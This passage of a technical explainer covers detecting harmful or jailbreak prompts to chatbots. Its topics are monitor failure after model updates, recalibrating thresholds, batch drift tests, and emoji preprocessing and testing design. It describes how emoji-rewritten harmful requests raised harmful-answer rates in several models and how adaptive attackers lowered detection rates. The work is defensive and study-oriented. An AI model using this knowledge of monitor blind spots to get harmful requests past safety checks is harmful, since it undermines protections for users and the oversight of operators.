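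Real updates do less damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of two chat models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Retraining the classifiers on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the internal states but lay in a different direction.

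A detector can also fail while its AUROC stays the same. In the earlier example of ten texts, the benign ones score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the detector flags any score of 5 or more. If an update adds 3 to every score, the order doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.92. But the detector now flags four of the five benign texts instead of one.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this pattern in real updates. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model, although AUROC fell by only 0.006. In one comparison, the false-alarm rate instead fell to about a twentieth of its earlier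 value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%.

Shire and Kim also tested a simple repair, in which they passed 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and set the threshold again from their scores. This brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases, but it does not always restore detection. After the Mistral update and the repair, the classifier caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to be free of harmful prompts. With a target of 1%, the threshold is near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push it above the score of every benign prompt. When this happened, the classifier caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

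### What this means for distances

All three studies tested trained classifiers, so applying their results to distance-based detectors is an inference. Replacing the chatbot does not affect a detector that uses a separate text encoder, as long as the encoder stays the same. Replacement is a problem for a detector that uses the chatbot's internal states, because the detector then compares vectors from the new model with a mean and covariance, or with neighbours, from the old one.

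A detector based on Mahalanobis distance may be more sensitive to model updates than a linear classifier. It responds to movement in any direction, while the classifier responds only to movement along the one direction it has learned. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments, 100 steps of training on Alpaca's general instructions moved the average benign prompt by 17.5 standard deviations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The movement was almost at right angles to the classifier's direction, and even at the worst layer the classifier's false-alarm rate was only 1.44 times its target. In the ideal Gaussian case, the same movement would raise a Mahalanobis detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 95%. Real features are correlated, so the true figure could be quite different.

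An operator would quickly notice a detector that flags nearly everything. Fixing it is also simpler than retraining a classifier. The developer embeds the reference texts again with the new model and recalculates the mean, covariance and threshold, which requires no new labels. This is possible only if the developer has kept the texts, because their old embeddings are not comparable with new ones.

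### New users and new attacks

Prompts change over time, even if the model stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,650 benign prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023. A text classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions raised the share of jailbreaks it caught from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

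This works only while attacks change gradually. If the classifier labels an entirely new kind of attack as benign, it then trains on that wrong label. The timeline is also partly simulated, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were sampled from 76 known ones according to their popularity on a website.

A one-class detector's reference set can go out of date, for example when a new emoji becomes popular, even though the detector has no list of attacks to update.

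*AdaptiveGuard*, from September 2025, tries to detect unfamiliar prompts and learn from them. Its guard model is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. It was also trained on another 17,176 jailbreaks to separate unfamiliar prompts from ordinary ones, so it is not a one-class detector. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if its distances to the safe and unsafe classes both exceed a threshold, which is set so that 99% of the training prompts count as familiar. The distances are calculated from the average of the prompt's token vectors in the second-to-last layer. AdaptiveGuard then uses LoRA to update the guard model on each unfamiliar prompt.

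The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, including 640 harmful requests in plain language. The detector flagged 992 jailbreaks as unfamiliar, or 94.5%, although the paper's text gives 95.5%. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The threshold should have flagged only 1%, but it was set using the model's training prompts, which probably explains the excess.

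For each type of jailbreak, the team updated the guard model on the detected prompts one at a time and tested it on 50 others. The model learned quickly, needing between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 2, compared with a median of 4 for Llama Guard. Updating with LoRA also caused little forgetting. The model's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% when the team updated all the weights. A single model that learned all ten types in sequence caught every test prompt of each type. But the team tested each type just after the model had learned it, so this result does not show whether the model still recognised the earlier types at the end.

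A more serious gap is that every unfamiliar prompt in the test was an attack, and the updates used only attacks that the detector had correctly identified. Real traffic also contains unfamiliar harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 2.6% of the updates would come from attacks. A guard model that learned to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe would block whatever is new, including friendly messages with a new emoji. A person or a slower, more thorough program would have to check the flagged prompts before the guard model learns from them.

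### Testing a batch of messages

Detection rates measured on a fixed set of attacks overstate how robust a detector is against attackers who know about it and adapt. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) recommends testing messages in batches as well as individually, in response to evidence that attackers can get past even the strongest defences that inspect one message at a time.

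A two-sample test checks whether two collections could plausibly come from the same distribution. Here, the collections are a batch of recent messages and earlier traffic without attacks. The proposed test uses a model's internal states, and it performed significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a set of jailbreaks.

Such a test can find patterns that are invisible in any single message. Suppose 75 of 1,500 messages are slight variations on one ordinary-looking request. Each lies inside the benign region and gets a normal anomaly score, but ordinary traffic would rarely contain so many messages so close together.

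A batch also makes small shifts easier to detect, because random differences between messages largely cancel out. In the ideal 1,024-dimensional case, a displacement of 5 standard deviations took only 14% of the shifted texts over the threshold of about 1,100. Suppose now that a share $\rho$ of a batch of $n$ messages has this displacement, and let $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ be the average of the rescaled embeddings. Multiplying its squared length by $n$ puts it on the same scale as the squared score of a single text:

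$$\mathbb{E}\big[n\lVert\bar{\mathbf{w}}\rVert^2\big]\approx 1024+25\,n\rho^2$$

In a batch of 1,500 messages, if 10% are shifted, the expected value is 1,399 and the test almost always detects the change. At 5%, the expected value is 1,118 and the test detects the change about 64% of the time. At 1%, the expected value is 1,028 and the chance of an alarm is about 6%, hardly more than the 5% for ordinary batches. Because the formula squares the share of shifted messages, a share ten times smaller requires a batch a hundred times larger. Reliably detecting a shift in 1 message per 1,000 would take about 6 million messages.

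Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured the effect on a different kind of abuse, in which someone sends a chatbot large numbers of queries in order to copy the model. Their test calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $k$ measures similarity and is close to 1 for neighbouring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The three terms average $k$ over pairs within the batch, pairs within the reference texts, and pairs with one text from each. If the batch and the reference texts come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

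The test caught 59% of 1,500-query batches with 5% attack queries, 94% of those with 10%, and all of those with 25% or more. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches. Individual attack queries were much harder to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Mahalanobis distance. In a smaller experiment with 5% attack queries, the test caught 74% of batches of 1,500 but only 1% of batches of 100. When the attackers took the detector into account, detection of batches with 5% attack queries fell from 84% to 70% on one dataset.

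A two-sample test cannot by itself clear or block a message, because its result applies to the whole batch. A flagged batch of 1,500 messages with 5% attacks still contains 1,425 harmless ones, so blocking it would reject 19 harmless messages for every attack. A batch that passes may still contain an attack, since one or two harmful messages in 1,500 barely affect the result. The 2026 proposal also identifies the features in which a batch differs from the reference traffic, and an operator could use these to decide which messages to inspect first. But ranking messages by such features means scoring them one at a time again, with the same risk of mistaking unfamiliar text for harmful text. (T3 has a related weakness, since its score for one message depends on the rest of the batch.)

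The reference traffic must be free of attacks. When Liu and colleagues used reference traffic containing 5% attack queries, the test flagged 63% of clean batches but only 0.3% of batches with 5% attack queries, because those batches matched the reference.

False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour produces more than one false alarm a day on average. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) replaces separate tests with a continuous series of imaginary bets. A program repeatedly predicts how new texts will differ from the reference texts and stakes part of its winnings on each prediction. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, so steadily growing winnings are evidence of a shift. The method controls the average time before a false alarm, and in experiments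 30 reference texts were enough for this.

An alarm also does not identify its cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can come from the prompts, the model, its search system or its tools. A major football tournament could set off the alarm by filling messages with flag and football emoji. Running the same stored prompts through the system at regular intervals would help narrow down the cause. If their embeddings change, the model has changed. If they stay the same while the live traffic shifts, the messages have changed, and someone has to read a sample to tell whether the cause is new users or new attacks.

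## How should emoji inputs be processed and tested?

Before a detector embeds a message, the developer can delete the emojis or replace them with words. The developer can also score more than one version of the message, or change the reference set instead of the message.

| Option | What it keeps | What it loses | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave emojis in | The whole message | Nothing | Emojis that are rare in the reference set |
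| Delete them | The words | Whatever the emojis meant | Sentences with a word missing |
| Translate them into words | The emojis' official meaning | Irony, slang and some tone | Literal names, such as "bomb", in harmless messages |
| Score both versions | Both readings | Nothing, but embedding costs double | Two chances to cross a threshold |
| Add ordinary emoji messages to the reference set | The whole message | Alarms caused by familiar emojis alone | Emojis missing from the added messages |

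The reference texts and the texts that set the threshold need the same processing as the live messages. If a developer converts emoji to words only in the live messages, the detector will treat a phrase like "smiling face with sunglasses" at the end of a recipe request as unusual.

### Why normalization leaves emojis in place

Many programs normalize text before they process it, usually to NFC, which standardizes characters that have more than one encoding. For example, a computer can store "é" as one code point or as an "e" followed by a combining accent, and NFC turns the second version into the first. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) restricts NFC to canonical mappings, which connect sequences that represent the same character and should always look the same. A smiley is not an alternative encoding of a word or a punctuation mark, so NFC does not change it.

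A stronger form, NFKC, also merges characters that differ mainly in appearance. It turns the circled M emoji into an ordinary M but leaves faces and hearts unchanged. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly because it can erase distinctions that affect meaning.

Neither form removes variation selectors, the invisible characters that specify a colour picture (U+FE0F) or a plain symbol (U+FE0E). A red heart can look the same in a chat app with or without U+FE0F, but the two strings differ and may get different embeddings. The Unicode Consortium publishes a file that lists the complete version of each emoji alongside the versions with missing selectors, so a developer can convert them all to one version. Since the standard advises against adding selectors to existing text without the user's instruction, the conversion should apply only to the detector's copy of the text.

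### What deletion removes

Deleting emojis can remove too little or too much. An emoji sequence counts as a single unit for editing, but a filter that removes only the visible pictures may leave behind joiners and selectors, which still produce tokens. A filter that removes every character with Unicode's emoji property would also delete ordinary numbers, such as the year in a sentence, because the property covers the digits 0 to 9, which begin the keycap emojis.

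Deleting emojis can also change whether a text is harmful. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested hate-speech classifiers on 3,930 short statements, including matched versions with and without emojis. In one set, a negative emoji at the end makes a neutral sentence about a new manager's identity hateful, so deleting the emoji changes the correct label to harmless. In other statements, an emoji stands for the group under attack, and deleting it removes the target from the sentence.

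In subtler cases, an emoji signals irony. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, includes a comment that calls someone a great patriot and ends with a laughing emoji. The emoji turns the compliment into mockery, so a detector that deletes it scores the comment as if the praise were sincere.

Shortening only the detector's copy creates another risk, because the chatbot still receives the emojis and so answers a different message from the one the detector scored.

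### What translation recovers

Translation replaces an emoji with its name, usually in words that are common in the encoder's training data. Every emoji has a short name, which the Unicode Consortium may change. Emoji that are single characters also have a permanent formal name, but this can be out of date. For example, the emoji with the short name "woman dancing" has the formal name "dancer". A developer should use one fixed version of the short-name list, because an update may change the embedding of the same message. The names must also be in the user's language, because an English name in a Bangla message makes the input unfamiliar in a second way.

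Translating an emoji into its official name loses meanings that users have given it. Kirk and colleagues found that Twitter users commonly used the "person wearing turban" emoji to mean Muslims, so a translated attack on Muslims would seem to be about people in turbans. Literal names can also cause false alarms. Translating a bomb emoji that only means shocking news adds the word "bomb" to a harmless message, which could bring it closer to a contrastive detector's harmful examples.

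Translating emojis into words has had mixed results with trained classifiers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, replacing emojis with words for the feelings they express raised a classifier's F1 from 0.63 to 0.75, but the test had only about 200 posts, and fewer than half contained emojis. *Battling Hateful Content in Indic Languages HASOC '21* (2021) reports that translation slightly lowered scores for detecting hate but helped with sorting hateful tweets into types. Translation also restored most of the accuracy that Aluguvelly's models had lost on sentence pairs.

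Cui and colleagues measured how translating emojis into words affects chatbots' answers. They rewrote 520 harmful requests with emojis, then made one version with the emojis translated and another with them deleted. GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the top rating for four of the seven models.

| Model | Original requests | With emojis | Emojis translated | Emojis deleted |
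|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 65.8% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 65.2% | 55.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 28.5% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 32.5% |

For GPT-4o, translation removed 51.8 points of the 65.8-percentage-point gap between the emoji versions and the original requests. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it removed only 10.0 points of a 57.5-point gap. The translated prompts were still worded differently from the originals, which probably explains most of the remaining gap. Translation is therefore an unreliable fix, at least for these 2024 models, and the experiment did not test it with an anomaly detector.

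### Two scores, or a broader reference set

A detector can score both the original and the translated message instead of choosing one, but this can produce more false alarms. Suppose it flags 5% of 10,000 harmless emoji messages in each version, and 300 of the messages in both. If one high score is enough for an alarm, there are 700 false alarms, or 7%. If both scores have to be high, there are 300, but the detector misses any attack that stands out in just one version. The developer can bring the first rule's false alarm rate back to 5% by putting the scores on a common scale and setting the threshold on the higher one.

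The gap between the two scores is less useful than it seems, because an unfamiliar emoji can raise the score of almost any text, harmful or not.

Broadening the reference set can prevent most false alarms on emojis without changing the input, but the developer first needs suitable messages. *Time to Take Emoji Seriously* (2019) describes emoji-rich conversation datasets as hard to find. In the customer-support dataset it uses, collected from Twitter, 170 of 2,000 exchanges contained an emoji.

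General web text contains even fewer emojis, and some of it is unsuitable. Cui and colleagues searched about 100,000 samples of web text for 61 emojis that were frequent in their prompts, and only 398 samples contained any of them. GPT-4o classified about a third of the 61 emojis as appearing in toxic contexts, such as fraud or illegal downloads. If a developer added this text without screening it, the detector would learn to treat toxic text as normal.

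For most one-class detectors, the best starting point is probably to leave emojis in and add screened messages from the service's own users to the training data. Where emojis often replace words, it is reasonable to also score a copy of each message with the emojis translated into words. Scoring only a copy with the emojis deleted is hard to justify.

### Judging the response as well

All of these options use only the prompt. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, scores the prompt together with the start of the chatbot's response, because the response can show how an ambiguous prompt was meant. A question about killing a "child", for example, may concern a computer process. The method has four steps:

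1. The developer names a category, such as "harmful or illegal". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit it and 200 that do not, and generates a response to each.
2. An encoder embeds every prompt and response, and the program joins the two vectors end to end.
3. The program fits one Gaussian to the pairs in the category and another to the rest.
4. For a new prompt, the program calculates the log-likelihood ratio after each token of the response. It stops once the probability of the category passes 99% or falls below 1%.

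If 20 tokens bring no decision, the prompt counts as normal. PROOD is thus a contrastive detector whose harmful examples are synthetic.

If each embedding has $d$ numbers, a full covariance matrix for the joined vectors has about $2d^2$ distinct entries. Tint keeps only $3d$ of them: the variance of every coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and the response. When he used the full matrix, F1 fell to zero on all three benchmarks. This is an extreme case of the estimation problem that affects Mahalanobis distance.

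PROOD reached an AUROC of 0.979 and an F1 of 0.934 in separating AdvBench's harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The best competing detector, COOD, reached 0.821 and 0.871. On OR-Bench, PROOD's average F1 was 0.927, only slightly above GPT-4's 0.911. PROOD did best on prompts that a chatbot cannot answer without outside tools, with an AUROC of 0.991.

However, some of the competitors' figures are inconsistent. COOD's reported FPR@95 on AdvBench is 7.8%, meaning that it wrongly flags 7.8% of ordinary prompts when it catches 95% of harmful ones. This implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922 ≈ 0.876, but the reported AUROC is 0.821. The harmful and ordinary prompts in that test also came from different collections, so PROOD may have benefited from differences in style.

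The main drawback is delay, since the user may have to wait while the chatbot generates up to 20 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that would take 0.4 seconds, plus the time to embed the response again after each token. If the prompt counts as normal, the chatbot can use the tokens it has already generated, which makes up most of the lost time. Tint reports no timings.

PROOD has not been tested on emojis. It might work well on them, because the response is often plain text even when the prompt is not. But Cui and colleagues found that chatbots tended to explain the emojis at length unless told to answer directly, and such an explanation could use up the 20 tokens before any sign of harm appeared. Gopinadh similarly reports that Qwen 2 gave many ambiguous answers to harmful emoji prompts. PROOD may also be partly detecting refusals, since Llama 3 probably refused many of the harmful prompts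 used to fit PROOD. That signal would be missing whenever an emoji prompt succeeded.

### A test with four groups of texts

To find out how emojis affect a detector, a developer needs benign and harmful texts, each with and without emojis. The threshold has to come from separate benign texts and stay fixed throughout. Suppose the results were:

| Texts | Flagged without emojis | Flagged with emojis |
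|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1% | 21% |
| Harmful | 60% | 80% |

Harmful and benign texts both show an increase of 20 percentage points, so the detector appears to be reacting to the emojis themselves. A test with only harmful texts would make this increase look like an improvement.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested Google's Perspective API. It correctly flagged 73% of the neutral sentences that a negative emoji made hateful, but it also wrongly flagged 65% of the versions without the emoji. Most of its apparent success therefore probably came from the mention of a protected group.

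Their test suite is the closest precedent for the four-group design. Perspective's accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on the main emoji statements than on versions without emojis, and another classifier's was 22 points lower. Training on emoji examples reduced the gap to between 3 and 8 points. However, these results are for trained classifiers. The suite's only harmless statements without emojis are also the neutral sentences, so it can't be used to estimate a general false-alarm rate. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) identifies a related weakness in tests of guard models, which have traditionally put less emphasis on whether a verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.

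People should label each version of a text separately, because an emoji can change the correct label. There were 289 *Hatemoji* statements that the three annotators disagreed about or marked as unrealistic, and the team replaced 119.

The results also need breaking down in four ways:

- **Type of edit.** An emoji can accompany a word, replace it or split it. In a smaller test by Cui and colleagues, putting words back in place of the emojis that had replaced them lowered GPT-4o's share of top-rated harmful answers from 64% to 40%. Removing the decorative emojis lowered it only to 58%.
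- **Emoji frequency.** The test should include emojis that are common in the reference set, rare in it and absent from it.
- **Language.** GPT-4o's share in the same study was 76% in French and 36% in Russian, though each figure comes from only 50 prompts.
- **Text length.** Short and long messages need separate results, and each needs a control version with ordinary tokens added instead of the emoji.

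The developer can then run the same texts through each processing option, with a new threshold for each one.

The number of texts determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a detector flags 30 of 3,000 benign emoji messages, the false-alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.99}{3000}}\approx0.0036$$

or about 0.36 percentage points. The true rate is therefore likely to be between 0.64% and 1.36%. At the rate in the customer-support data, collecting 3,000 exchanges with emojis would mean searching about 35,000. For a subgroup of 300 messages with 3 false alarms, the plausible range widens to about 0.2% to 2.9%. Three types of edit, three levels of frequency, five languages and three lengths make 135 combinations, or about 22 messages each, so the developer should report each factor separately rather than every combination.

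The calculation assumes 3,000 independent messages. Kirk and colleagues generated their 2,126 main statements from 88 templates by swapping in different groups and emojis, and results from the same template tend to be correlated. Such a sample gives a less precise estimate than the same number of independent messages would.

Testing the same texts with and without emojis gives a more precise measure of the change that emojis cause. Suppose a detector flags 30 of 3,000 benign texts without emojis and 60 with them, including 20 that it flags in both versions. The false-alarm rate then rises by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.46 points. With two unrelated samples of 3,000 texts each, the margin would be about 0.61 points.

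Detection rates are further from 0% or 100%, so they are harder to measure precisely. With Maddula's 300 harmful pairs, a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points in each version. That is precise enough to notice a collapse in detection, but noticing a small loss would need a larger sample.
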